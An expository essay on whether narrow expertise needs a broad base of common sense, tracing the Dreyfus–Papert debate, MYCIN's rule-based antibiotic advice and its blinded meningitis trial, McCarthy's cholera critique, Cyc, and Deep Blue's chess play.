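# Whether narrow expertise needs the whole of human thought beneath it, and how to find out

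## The question, and what would count as an answer

Expertise is reliable performance in a field at or above the level of its accomplished human practitioners. Chess masters have it, and so do good pathologists, translators and research mathematicians. These people also know a great deal that seems unrelated to their work, such as that water runs downhill, that people bear grudges and that shops close at night. This everyday knowledge of objects, people and events, together with the ability to reason with it, is called common sense, and nearly every adult has it.

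The question is whether narrow expertise depends on the rest of human thought. It became practical in the 1950s, when researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) began to write programs that could prove theorems in logic or play checkers but do nothing else. Such a program is a narrow system, meaning that it performs well in one domain (a bounded set of problems) and has little or no ability outside it. People with one brilliant skill and severe difficulties elsewhere raise a similar question, as do animals trained to sort medical images. Some writers take these cases as proof that expertise can exist on its own. Others reply that the cases are too simple to be good evidence, or that a human in the background does the essential part.

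The strong form of the dependence claim is that an expert in any domain must have a base of knowledge and ability as wide as ordinary human thought. We can call such a base a "coextensive foundation."

### What a counterexample would refute

The strong form is a universal statement, so one sound counterexample refutes it. The counterexample could be a person, animal or machine that performs at expert level in one domain without a foundation as broad as human thought. It is sound only if its performance reaches the level of accomplished practitioners, it truly lacks that breadth, and nobody supplies the breadth from outside while it works. If a program does well because a doctor discards its silly suggestions, its success shows only that the two can divide the job between them, and leaves open whether the job requires common sense.

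Even if the strong form were refuted, several weaker claims could still be true, and most people drawn to the strong form would probably be satisfied with one of them.

| Claim | What would count against it |
| --- | --- |
| Every domain requires a coextensive foundation | One expert, in any domain, that lacks one |
| Some domains require it | An expert that lacks it in the very domain named; success elsewhere is beside the point |
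| Expertise requires common sense, though not the rest of human thought | An expert with no common sense |
| Expertise requires a general ability to learn | An expert that cannot learn outside its domain, or cannot learn at all |
| Breadth is unnecessary but makes expertise cheaper to reach | A fair comparison of costs in which the narrow route comes out no dearer |

A chess program that beats every human player refutes the strong form. If the program also lacks common sense, it refutes the claim that all expertise requires common sense, which could then hold only in particular domains. If engineers wrote its rules by hand and it never learned anything, it also counts against the claim about learning, unless one treats the engineers' learning as part of the system. It doesn't test the claim about cost, because a narrow program would still be an expert even if it cost ten times as much to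 build as a broad one.

Humans may be unable to become experts in law without an ordinary childhood, but a machine might be able to. The strong form covers every possible expert, so such a machine would be a counterexample to it, but not to the claim about humans.

### The case for the strong form

The best argument for the strong form comes from the work of Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart, who worked on computers and operations research. According to *Hubert Dreyfus* (Brey, 2001), Hubert was teaching theories of knowledge and perception at MIT in the early 1960s when his students told him that the computer had made those theories obsolete. The RAND Corporation, the research organisation where Stuart worked, then hired Hubert to assess its AI program, and he concluded that the program was on the wrong track altogether. The researchers he criticised assumed that whatever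 people understand can be restated as explicit rules that hold regardless of context. If they were right, knowledge can be divided by subject, and a machine could be given the rules of medicine without the rules of cookery or courtship.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), argue that narrow expertise cannot be separated from the commonsense understanding people share. They begin with Martin Heidegger's example of a hammer. A carpenter's skill with a hammer makes sense only amid other equipment (nails), purposes (a house that somebody wants) and social roles (a trade). Nobody has to learn this context as a list of facts. They then distinguish a universe from a world. The physical universe is a set of interrelated facts, and a physicist can model one part of it in isolation and add other parts later. A world, such as that of business or the theatre, is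 a body of objects, purposes, skills and practices. They argue that such worlds are local elaborations of the one commonsense world that everybody shares, and that each presupposes the whole. To extend their example, a theatre manager cannot get by on facts about theatre alone, because the manager also has to know that audiences hate to sit in the cold, that a bereaved actor may not go on tonight, and that a joke about the mayor may lose the theatre its grant.

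They add that common sense may not be a store of facts. A child who plays for years with liquids and solids learns to recognise typical cases and respond to them, and need not have any theory of liquids, explicit or hidden. Anyone who tries to write the theory down either relies on more common sense to interpret it or ends up with formulas too complicated for a child's mind. They cite the history of AI as evidence. Around 1970, researchers at MIT built "microworlds", miniature domains such as a simulated set of blocks that a program could move on command. The researchers hoped to enlarge and join these domains until they approached the real world, but did not succeed.

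Together, these points imply the strong form of the claim. If every field of skill presupposes the whole of everyday life, and everyday life is know-how that nobody can divide into separate parts, then nobody can acquire skill in any field without all of that know-how.

The two halves of the argument are not equally well supported. The history of AI supports the claim that common sense is very hard to write down, but common sense could be hard to write down and still be irrelevant to reading an electrocardiogram. For the claim that each field draws on the common background, the brothers offer descriptions that are persuasive for hammers and theatres. The dispute is over whether the claim holds for every field that has experts.

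The Dreyfus brothers extended the worry to neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules. A network has to treat new cases as a person would, but the examples alone don't determine which new cases count as similar. *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992) retells what it calls a legend about an army project. A network learned to tell photographs of woods with half-hidden tanks from photographs of the same woods without them, then failed completely on a new batch. The photographers had taken the tank pictures on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. The brothers concluded that a network would have to share the human brain's size, architecture and socialisation to generalise as people do. In 1988 they had also required human needs and emotions, and a body that can be hurt.

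### The exception for isolated domains

Yet in the same 1992 paper they make an exception. Dreyfus and Dreyfus see "no obvious theoretical reason" why neural networks should fail in domains such as chess, where biological needs and desires play little or no role and learned social behaviour is largely irrelevant. They thought the practical problems immense and success far from certain. But anyone who accepts that a machine could become an expert at chess without human needs and a human upbringing has given up the strong form of the claim, that every domain requires them. The weaker claim covers only domains that are hard to isolate from bodily needs and social life, and how much these matter is a factual question to be answered for each domain separately.

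It is not always clear whether a domain can be isolated from everyday intuition. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, an essay from about 1997, count disease diagnosis among the domains that AI researchers had found they could isolate in this way. That description fits interpreting a blood test well enough, but not listening to a patient describe when the pain began and working out what she is leaving out.

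In that essay they call such programs impressive within their narrow areas, but say flatly that expert systems, meaning programs built from the rules that experts report, are never as good as the experts. They base this on their account of how people acquire a skill in five stages. A novice driver shifts gear when the speedometer needle points to ten miles an hour. An advanced beginner listens to the engine. A competent driver chooses a plan and worries about it. A proficient driver senses at once that the car is going too fast for the curve, but still has to work out what to do. An expert responds without deliberating and no longer uses the rules. When asked for them, he recites what he learned at school, so a program built from his answers performs like a well-drilled learner.

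This account sets a limit on one way of building experts. It does not show that an expert's skill draws on the whole of human thought, and one of the brothers' own demonstrations suggests that it may not. Stuart Dreyfus had the international master Julio Kaplan add numbers read to him at about one a second while playing chess at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. Kaplan more than held his own. This was an informal trial with one player, but a skill that works this well while conscious reasoning is occupied seems fairly independent of that reasoning.

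### Gobet and Papert in reply

Fernand Gobet, a psychologist who studies chess players, thinks the Dreyfus account of skill is wrong even about chess. His *Reply to Dreyfus and Rousse (2018)* (Gobet, 2018) cites experiments in which Adriaan de Groot asked strong players to think aloud over a position. All the transcripts in de Groot's book contain evidence of search, meaning that players worked through possible continuations. They did so even for an ordinary position that reminded several of them of ones they knew, where the Dreyfus account predicts that an expert should just see the move. Gobet's paper replies to *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"* (Dreyfus and Rousse, 2018), in which Stuart Dreyfus and the philosopher B. Scot Rousse complained of caricature and said their model allows experts to deliberate when they are unsure. They also repeated Stuart's 1982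 point that looking ahead works in chess because a position on the board is objective and complete, so an imagined future position means as much to the player as the present one. For this reason, we shouldn't infer from chess that experts in other fields decide in the same way.

Gobet has the stronger argument about what chess players do, but it bears only indirectly on whether expertise needs breadth. An expert who calculates might still need everything learned in everyday life to know what is worth calculating. The remark about complete positions is more useful, because it explains why chess should be the easy case and gives a reason not to treat a result about chess as a result about medicine or law.

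Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, attacked Hubert Dreyfus's work in a very rude memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He was answering papers from 1965 to 1967, so he does not address the Dreyfus brothers' later argument about worlds. But he separates three assertions that he thought had been confused: that computers have some limit in principle, that AI research has stagnated, and that the limit lies only a little beyond existing programs. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others, because a limit at some unspecified point has no bearing on research, and a slow decade doesn't show where the limit is.

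Papert's better-known example is Arthur Samuel's checkers program. Samuel did not try to copy human thinking, apart from the end result of winning. For Papert, the work was scientifically valuable because it showed that a very simple algorithm can sometimes get the same results as the intuitive human mind. How a skill feels from the inside is therefore a poor guide to what a machine needs to have it, which is a problem for any argument that starts from the experience of carpenters. The example is weaker, though, if the topic is expertise in the strict sense. According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, Samuel said that the program once beat a state champion, who then beat it in six games by mail.

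Papert was also critical of narrow programs. He wrote that a program that does one thing well is more like an "idiot savant" than an intelligent man. A machine that used simple tools in a carpenter's shop might need far more knowledge than any program of the time contained, including knowledge of light and shadow, perspective, and what makes a pile of objects stable. He and Dreyfus agree that carpentry takes a great deal of background, but they disagree about whether anyone could know in advance, from philosophy, that a machine cannot have it.

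### Minsky's reversal

Marvin Minsky, who ran the MIT laboratory with Papert, reversed the usual view by arguing that much expert thinking is simpler than children's play. In *Uncommon Sense*, a section of *The Society of Mind* (1986), he uses this to explain why programmers managed adult tasks before childish ones. By 1956 a computer could handle difficult logic problems, and five years later another program could do the calculus taught at college, but nobody managed until the 1970s to build a robot with good enough sight and movement to stack a child's blocks into towers. Neither the logic program nor the calculus program contained more than about a hundred facts, most of them similar. A child building a house of blocks has to deal with shapes, colours, space, time, support and balance, and keep track of what she is doing.

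Each type of knowledge takes effort to acquire, because it needs its own form of representation and skills for working with that form. A specialist makes this effort once and then adds similar cases. Common sense requires the same effort for many types of knowledge, as well as a way to manage the whole collection.

Minsky thus agrees with the Dreyfus brothers that common sense is the hard part, but his examples suggest the opposite conclusion about expertise. If a specialist's knowledge is small and uniform, perhaps a machine can have it without the rest. His programs do not prove this, because college calculus is a student's accomplishment, so neither program is a counterexample to the strong form. The lawyers and doctors he goes on to mention, who pick up new cases in their own field so easily, all acquired common sense as children, before they specialised. Minsky explains why specialised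 knowledge is easy to add, but not whether anybody can have it with nothing underneath.

### Performance and understanding

Some people will feel that all this talk of results misses what makes an expert. An expert, they would say, understands the subject.

In *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts*, Waters and Gobet define an expert as someone whose results are vastly superior to those of most of the population. They admit that researchers have no agreed definition, and they speak of machine experts as well as human ones. Their list of conditions for developing expertise does not include breadth of knowledge, only these: an environment with regularities to learn, fast and accurate feedback, and long structured practice. This is weak evidence that breadth is unnecessary, because nearly everyone psychologists study has it, so researchers could easily overlook its role.

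In *Where lies the grail?*, Hasselberger and Lott (2023) ask for more than results. They contrast "efficient task-completion" with "intelligent engagement in activity", and they hold that human common sense is conceptually tied to practical wisdom, or good judgement about how to act and live well. A program such as AlphaZero, which taught itself to beat human players at chess and Go, works in what they call a toy world, where the goal is exact and the possible moves are limited from the start. Their standard may well be right for human-level intelligence, which is their subject.

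If a standard of this kind becomes part of the definition of "expert", the claim that expertise requires breadth becomes true by definition, and no trial can test it. Suppose that nobody counts as an expert physician without understanding what illness does to a person's work, family and courage. Then a program without that understanding would not be an expert physician, even if it diagnosed and treated patients better than every doctor alive. The definition may still be a good one, since it includes something patients want from doctors, but adopting it only settles how to use the word.

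The same thing can happen in the other direction, when the domain is defined too narrowly. Some machine will master any domain that is small enough, as a pocket calculator has mastered long division. If the domain is "choosing a drug from a completed laboratory form", most of what might have required common sense has been removed before the test begins. A fair statement of the question defines the domain as its practitioners understand it, including the awkward cases.

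Papert noticed that critics can also keep adding conditions for intelligence as machines meet the earlier ones. They say a chess program is not intelligent because people programmed it. If the program learned to play, they object that it learned under special conditions and not through conversation in English.

Much of the question is still factual. Anyone who thinks understanding matters can name things that a person can do with it but not without it, such as explaining a decision to a frightened patient, noticing that the laboratory has probably swapped two samples, or declining to answer a question that makes no sense. We can include these tasks in the domain beforehand and then test whether a narrow system manages them. The only view such a test cannot address is that a system might do all of them and still understand nothing. That view may be true, but it concerns the nature of understanding,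 and someone who holds it can agree with everyone else about what the system can do.

### Why the matter calls for study

Both answers to the remaining question are logically possible. We can imagine a machine that diagnoses infections superbly without knowing that patients are alive, or a long series of machines that also lack this knowledge and each fail as soon as a case is unusual. Analysing the meanings of "expert" and "infection" will not show which description is true.

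People have nevertheless made confident claims about such questions, and some were definite enough to check. Dreyfus and Dreyfus quote Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in 1985 they still could not. Hubert Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Papert arranged a game between him and Richard Greenblatt's program at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. He protested afterwards that he had been describing existing programs, not making a prediction. Around 1997 the brothers wrote that computers that follow masters' rules had still not reached master-level performance. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, that year, but its builders relied on search far more than on anybody's rules, so the brothers' claim can perhaps be defended.

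Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe the fate of rule-based AI as the outcome of "an empirical test" of a philosophical tradition, which the tradition failed. If the failures of programs count in such a test, it is hard to see why the successes should not. One sound success would even refute the strong form, while a failure shows only that a machine of a certain size and design fell short, and the next one may not. Papert made this complaint in 1968, when he accused Dreyfus of drawing conclusions about all digital computers from the puny machines of the first decade.

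The answer may well also differ from one domain to another. In the early 1980s John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, gave a lecture on the common sense that expert systems lack. A member of the audience objected that saying programs need common sense was like saying that a man who could fly would not have to pay for his airline ticket. McCarthy replied in *Common Sense Reasoning* that the need for common sense "is not a truism", since programs can do many useful things without it. Chess programs, for example, had none. He thought many other kinds of program would be useless until they had some. He was less sure about MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on infections. The physician was supposed to supply the common sense, and it was not clear whether the program also needed some of its own.

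## Medical advice from MYCIN, a program without common sense

MYCIN is a useful case because specialists judged its advice in a blinded trial and McCarthy described in some detail what it lacked. Researchers at Stanford University began the project in 1972. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter in the project's own account, they wanted a program that would warn doctors about inappropriate antibiotic prescriptions, but realised that it would first have to be an expert in choosing antibiotics. Edward Shortliffe, a medical student who had come across AI in a computer science course, developed MYCIN for his doctoral dissertation. Its name is an ending shared by many antibiotics.

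The problem is hard for doctors too. A patient with a serious infection often needs treatment before the laboratory can identify the organism causing it. The doctor has to infer the likely organisms from partial evidence and choose drugs that work against them, while allowing for side effects and allergies.

### How the program reached its advice

MYCIN stored its medical knowledge as if-then rules, 200 of them in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. A specialist stated each rule in English and a programmer translated it into code. Under one rule, an organism is probably a streptococcus if it is gram-positive (the result of a standard staining test), is round, and grows in chains. The specialist gave this conclusion a certainty factor of .7.

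In *Details of the Consultation System*, Shortliffe explains that a certainty factor is a number between −1 and +1 that expresses how far the evidence supports a hypothesis. A factor of +1 means the hypothesis is certain, −1 means the evidence has effectively disproved it, and 0 means there is either no evidence or an even balance of evidence for and against it. Evidence that gives a hypothesis a certainty factor of .7 gives its negation −.7, whereas a probability of .7 would leave .3 for the negation.

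A consultation works backwards from the decision to the facts, a method called backward chaining. The program starts with one goal rule: if some organism requires treatment, draw up a list of suitable drugs and pick the best. To find out whether an organism requires treatment, it looks up the relevant rules. Under one rule, an organism requires treatment if it is associated with significant disease. The program then looks up the rules about significance. Under one of these, an organism is probably significant if it came from a normally sterile part of the body. No rule can establish where a sample came from, so the program asks the doctor. It also asks for most laboratory results without first trying to infer them.

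The doctor can answer any question by typing WHY, and the program then displays the rule it is currently testing. In an example from van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, the program asks whether the laboratory added penicillinase, an enzyme that breaks down penicillin, to a blood culture. The first WHY brings up the rule that, if it did, there is weak evidence (.4) that the organism is a contaminant. A second brings up the rule that an organism from a sterile source, if it is not a contaminant, is strong evidence (.9) of significant disease. A third brings up the rule that an organism associated with significant disease definitely requires treatment (1.0).

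Once the doctor has answered, the numbers pass back up the chain. Suppose an organism is certainly gram-negative (1.0), probably rod-shaped (.8), and probably anaerobic, meaning that it grows without oxygen (.7). One of MYCIN's rules concludes, with a factor of .6, that an organism with these features is a bacteroides. Every condition must score above .2, or the program drops the rule. If they all do, it takes the lowest score and multiplies it by the rule's own factor:

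certainty that the organism is a bacteroides = min(1.0, .8, .7) × .6 = .7 × .6 = .42

Since .42 is above .2, the program can apply a rule that lists drugs for bacteroides: clindamycin and chloramphenicol, each marked .99, then erythromycin (.57), tetracycline (.28) and carbenicillin (.27). If the patient has meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord, another rule removes clindamycin and erythromycin, leaving chloramphenicol at the top. The program also checks for allergies and other reasons to avoid a drug, and calculates the dose.

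The arithmetic would come out the same if we replaced "bacteroides" and "meningitis" with arbitrary codes. The chain doesn't depend on what a bacterium is or why anyone would want to get rid of one. MYCIN did have a procedure for what van Melle calls "commonsense" deductions, which spared the doctor some silly questions. For example, if the doctor had already identified an organism with certainty, the program looked up its shape and stain in a table instead of asking, but this required only facts about bacteria.

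MYCIN's certainty factors were somewhat makeshift. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe later described the factors' theoretical and practical limits and recommended belief networks, which are similar but firmly based on probability theory. MYCIN's performance therefore probably owed more to the content of its rules than to how it combined them.

### A blinded test against specialists

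*Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN's advice on meningitis with that of nine human prescribers. An earlier test on blood infections had been hard to interpret because the judging was not blind and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment.

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, an article reprinted in edited form, describes a test of the program on ten difficult cases. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose them from a county hospital's records. They included tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis, with no more than three viral cases. A written summary of each case gave the history, examination, laboratory results and the patient's course in hospital before treatment. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford received only the information in these summaries. The eight were five faculty specialists in infectious disease,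 a postdoctoral fellow in that field, a resident and a medical student. They could consult any books and take as long as they wanted. To the nine resulting prescriptions for each case, the researchers added the one that the patient's own doctors had given.

Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on managing meningitis, judged the prescriptions. They did not know who had written each one, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program. Each judge first recommended a treatment, then rated each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The table counts the first two ratings as approval.

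| Prescriber | Approvals (out of 80) | Cases in which most judges approved (out of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism (out of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Patient's own doctors | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
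| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, but it beat the best specialist by only two ratings in eighty. The statistical test that Yu and colleagues report shows that the ten prescribers were not all equally good (p < 0.01), but not that MYCIN was better than the Stanford faculty. It seems fair to conclude that MYCIN was about as good as the faculty, though Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases are not many.

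MYCIN's score of 65% was higher than the five faculty specialists' average of 55.5%. The judges often disagreed. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin for a meningococcal infection, as four judges had recommended. The other four wanted chloramphenicol as well and rated penicillin alone as unacceptable. MYCIN also fell short of a majority in two other cases, where it again prescribed penicillin and most judges preferred two drugs. Prescribing fewer drugs has merits. The patients' own doctors had given two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

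Yu and colleagues attributed MYCIN's success to its detailed, up-to-date knowledge and its thoroughness. It never left out a rare disease once someone had entered it, and it used small clues, such as a week of headaches before admission, which pointed to tuberculosis.

In the trial, no doctor screened MYCIN's advice for foolish suggestions before the judges saw it, and its drugs still covered every treatable organism. Within this task, it didn't need a person's common sense to correct its output. But somebody had already examined the patient, ordered the tests and written up the findings, and every case was meningitis, which MYCIN's rules covered. The human prescribers worked from the same summaries, so the comparison was fair, but it tested only one part of a specialist's job.

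### The cholera patient

McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, accepted that MYCIN performed as well as experts in bacterial disease. But he complained that expert systems are brittle, meaning that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers intended and usually don't detect their own limits. If a user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the course ended.

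McCarthy traced the trouble to what the program could represent. It had variables for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but none for doctors, hospitals, illness or death. In a sense, it did not represent patients either. It collected many facts about the current patient but never compared one patient's infection with another's, so modifying it to learn from experience would have been difficult.

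MYCIN failed differently on new diseases. Doctors came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after the team had finished the program. When a user entered a bacterium that was not on its list, MYCIN replied "unrecognized response". This was much safer than its failure on cholera, when it recognized the bacterium and gave confident but probably fatal advice. MYCIN accepted terms for some cases it could not handle competently, and nothing in the program marked those cases.

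McCarthy's lecture *Common Sense Knowledge* also describes what a more advanced MYCIN might need. It would have to predict the effects of its own advice. The existing program could not tell a doctor what might go wrong if he gave the patient penicillin, or tell a hospital administrator when the patient could go home. The more advanced version would also have to deal with simultaneous events, since the cholera patient loses fluid while the antibiotic works. McCarthy considered this a major unsolved problem for the whole of AI.

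An advanced version of MYCIN might also need to represent what other people know and want. It could then use the fact that Dr Smith will know about cholera because he specialises in tropical medicine, or that a patient won't take a nasty medicine unless somebody convinces him he must. A robot physician would also need knowledge of everyday physics. People know that a glass of water knocked off a table will break and that the water won't splash ten feet, though hardly anyone could calculate either result.

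McCarthy doubted that rules like MYCIN's could represent such knowledge adequately. Most people know that colliding objects often make a noise, and they can use this fact to make a noise, avoid one, explain one, or predict that a dog will bark when an intruder steps on the gravel. A rule like MYCIN's ties a fact to one procedure. *Common Sense Reasoning* points out that people also withdraw conclusions when they learn more. You might decide to ask a friend for a lift because he has a car, change your mind when you hear that the car is at the garage, and change it back when you hear that it will be ready in half an hour. In standard logic, adding premises never removes a conclusion. McCarthy had developed a method called circumscription that lets a program withdraw conclusions. For example, a program can assume that birds fly unless it is told otherwise, and its programmers can later add that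 penguins don't, without rewriting what is already there.

MYCIN's advice for the cholera patient may have been wrong because the program lacked medical knowledge, not common sense. Replacing lost fluid is ordinary treatment, and a programmer could have corrected the advice with one more rule. But a person without that rule could still see that the patient is losing fluid faster than the drug can cure him, and could apply the same reasoning to the next disease. Both explanations fit the case. The choice between them matters much more if the exceptions never run out than if a specialist can list them in an afternoon.

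McCarthy thought that MYCIN could do without predictions because of its particular domain. If some antibiotic were useful only in patients without a fever, the program might have had to plan how to bring the fever down first. He added that if he had known more about bacterial diseases, he might have concluded that treatment does sometimes require planning.

### The people around the program

After the lecture, an audience member argued that at least two of the three participants in a consultation (the program, the physician and the patient) need common sense to keep the patient safe. If only one had it, the questioner said, it would have to be the patient, who would leave. McCarthy replied by assigning common sense to the physician and leaving open whether MYCIN needed any.

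The doctor supplied a good deal. The doctor had to decide that MYCIN was the right program to use and, if the patient had cholera, look elsewhere for how to treat the diarrhoea. The doctor also had to describe the patient in the program's vocabulary. Shortliffe notes that an open question about the diagnosis might get the answer "a meningeal inflammation that is probably of infectious origin", which the program would have to recognise as meningitis. So MYCIN asked whether there was evidence of meningitis, and the doctor answered yes or no. Doctors could also express uncertainty as numbers. Asked whether an organism grew in clumps, chains or pairs, a doctor could give clumps a 6, chains a 3 and pairs a −8, and the program divided these by ten to get certainty factors.

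The specialists who provided the rules had made their contribution earlier. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* describes the links that such rules make between data and hypotheses as a condensed form of underlying models of disease, and argues that only those models can justify the links. For example, doctors avoid giving tetracycline to young children because it can stain their growing teeth. A rule that bars the drug below a certain age gives the right advice without mentioning teeth or that people dislike having stained ones.

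Having had good teachers should not disqualify MYCIN, since human students also learn rules from people who never tell them the reasons. Help during the consultation could count against it, but in the 1979 trial the only such help was the case summary. MYCIN is therefore a fairly good counterexample to the claim that every expert needs a coextensive foundation, if the domain is choosing drugs for meningitis from such a summary. But it was not an expert in treating infections as doctors practise it, which includes seeing the occasional patient with cholera, and a human had to supply the knowledge it lacked.

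Hospitals had not adopted MYCIN when McCarthy wrote, so routine practice could not show how well this arrangement worked. He asked experts in the area whether it would be appropriate to sell the program to doctors for their microcomputers. Some said it would, provided somebody kept it up to date. Others said it was not even close to usable, because it could not detect when a case was beyond its limits. McCarthy suspected that this view came partly from programmers' habit of thinking their users are idiots.

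### Whether an expert system needs broader knowledge

Edward Feigenbaum, one of the founders of Stanford's work on expert systems, saw their narrowness more favourably. In the 1960s he had helped to start DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of organic molecules from laboratory data. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes it as the first AI program to emphasise specialised knowledge over general problem-solving methods. In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (2003) counts tens of thousands of later expert systems and treats each one as an experiment. He thinks the most important result is that a program needs extensive knowledge of its domain to perform well on complex tasks, and that powerful reasoning methods matter far less. If he fell seriously ill, he would want his colleagues to rush him to Stanford's medical school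 rather than its mathematics department, even though some of the world's most powerful reasoners worked in mathematics.

This is a good argument against relying on reasoning power alone. It doesn't show whether doctors need common sense, because the mathematicians have that too. The expert systems are better evidence. Feigenbaum says some performed at a world-class level despite lacking breadth. But a count of systems is weaker evidence than trials like the one on meningitis. It doesn't show how often a user intervened, or how the same systems would have done with a broader base of knowledge.

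Feigenbaum was also involved in a proposal that gives breadth a larger role. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, a 1987 paper by Lenat that he and Feigenbaum expanded for publication in 1991, starts from much the same lesson. Its Knowledge Principle holds that a program must know a great deal about the world in which it operates to perform a complex task well. Its Breadth Hypothesis adds that intelligent behaviour in unexpected situations requires the ability to fall back on increasingly general knowledge and to draw analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields. A doctor who had never seen cholera might fall back on the fact that nobody survives long without water, or think of how hospitals replace the fluid that burn patients lose.

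The Breadth Hypothesis allows that a narrow program can do expert work on the cases its builders expected, as MYCIN did in the trial. It is therefore weaker than the claim that every expert needs the whole of human thought as a foundation. Lenat calls it a "plausible extension" of the Knowledge Principle and says that researchers must test such ideas by experiment, on large problems. How much it implies for a given profession depends on how often unexpected cases arise and how much harm a wrong answer does.

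McCarthy wanted to know whether programmers could give MYCIN knowledge of events in time by adding rules, or would have to rewrite it from scratch. He guessed that it needed a new foundation, but that its existing rules could be kept more or less intact. If he was right, common sense would make MYCIN safer and easier to extend, but its specialised knowledge did not depend on common sense and could be built first.

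The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith was much less sympathetic in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991), his reply to Lenat and Feigenbaum. He objected that they went straight from sweeping hypotheses to engineering details, without much theory of what knowledge is. They treated knowledge as a stock of explicit statements. Smith thought that what a statement means depends on its use and circumstances, and that an intelligent system has to take part in the world it represents. His view is close to the Dreyfus brothers' argument. If he is right, adding more statements to MYCIN would not have given it what the physician had.

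In 1984 Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand as facts and rules that a computer could use. He expected that once Cyc contained enough of them, it would begin to learn by reading. Feigenbaum says that graduates in philosophy, religion and other subjects did most of the encoding, and that computer scientists did not much like the work. Cyc grew to about 30 million assertions and took about $200 million and 2,000 person-years, but it never reached the promised stage of learning on its own. The company behind it survived, though its known commercial products relied on standard techniques that its competitors also used.

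Cyc is further evidence that common sense is very hard to write down, but it is much weaker evidence about the Breadth Hypothesis. Cyc never performed on public benchmarks, so outsiders could not tell whether an expert system built on it handled surprises better than one without it. It is also unclear whether Cyc, even with 30 million assertions, ever had the breadth the hypothesis calls for.

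## Chess mastery without general intelligence

MYCIN needed a doctor to examine the patient and put the findings into its vocabulary. A chess program needs no such help, because the position on the board contains almost everything that bears on the next move, so chess is a cleaner test of whether an expert needs breadth. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program that could beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence and be just as temperamental as people. If you offered it a game, it might tell you that it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

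Hofstadter argues that real intelligence depends on a "total overview capacity", the ability to stop following a procedure, look at it from outside and change it. He thinks a program with roughly the human degree of this ability would not be limited to chess. Boredom is one sign of the ability. In a passage quoted in William Davis's review of the book, Hofstadter says that people get bored with something when they have mapped out the limits of what it can do, which may be long before they have seen it do everything. The chess programs of the 1970s lacked this ability. In another passage, reprinted in Rutgers University's *Lecture 6 Quotes*, he points out that a standard chess program doesn't monitor itself and so has no information about where its moves come from.

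His prediction would be wrong if a program with no overview of anything beat the best chess player in the world.

### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue chose its moves by looking ahead and scoring the positions it reached. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes it as a complex handcrafted evaluation combined with alpha-beta pruning, a search method. An evaluation turns a position into a number, usually in hundredths of a pawn, by adding up factors such as extra pieces and king safety.

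The search assumes that each side will choose its best move. Suppose the program has found that move A leaves it at least half a pawn ahead, whatever the opponent does. It then turns to move B, and the first reply it examines leaves it two pawns behind. It can drop B at once, because that reply already makes B worse than A, whatever the other replies lead to. This pruning gives the same answer as a full search to the same depth, with much less work.

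Kasparov wrote in The New York Review of Books that Deep Blue examined 200 million possibilities a second, and that AI researchers were dismayed to get a champion that played like a machine, without human creativity or intuition. In IEEE Spectrum's *How Computer Chess Changed Programming*, a member of the Deep Blue team says they solved the problem by engineering, not by "digging into the essence of human intelligence", although the search was more selective than "brute force" suggests. The team gave the program a great deal of human knowledge, all of it about chess: the rules, a method for evaluating positions, opening moves prepared with the help of grandmasters, and statistics from a large collection of master games.

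Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov in February 1996 but lost the match 4 to 2 (Horgan, *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*). It won the 1997 rematch 3½ to 2½. Friedel (2026), in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*, calls this the first time a machine beat a world champion in standard tournament play. A one-point margin over six games is weak evidence that Deep Blue was the better player. But a counterexample only has to perform as well as accomplished practitioners, and a program that can hold the world champion to an even match does that.

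Between the two matches, the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Deep Blue could not say whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one, or what checkmate is. It had no concept of strategies or forks, and it could not learn. It could only produce "a next move of extraordinary quality."

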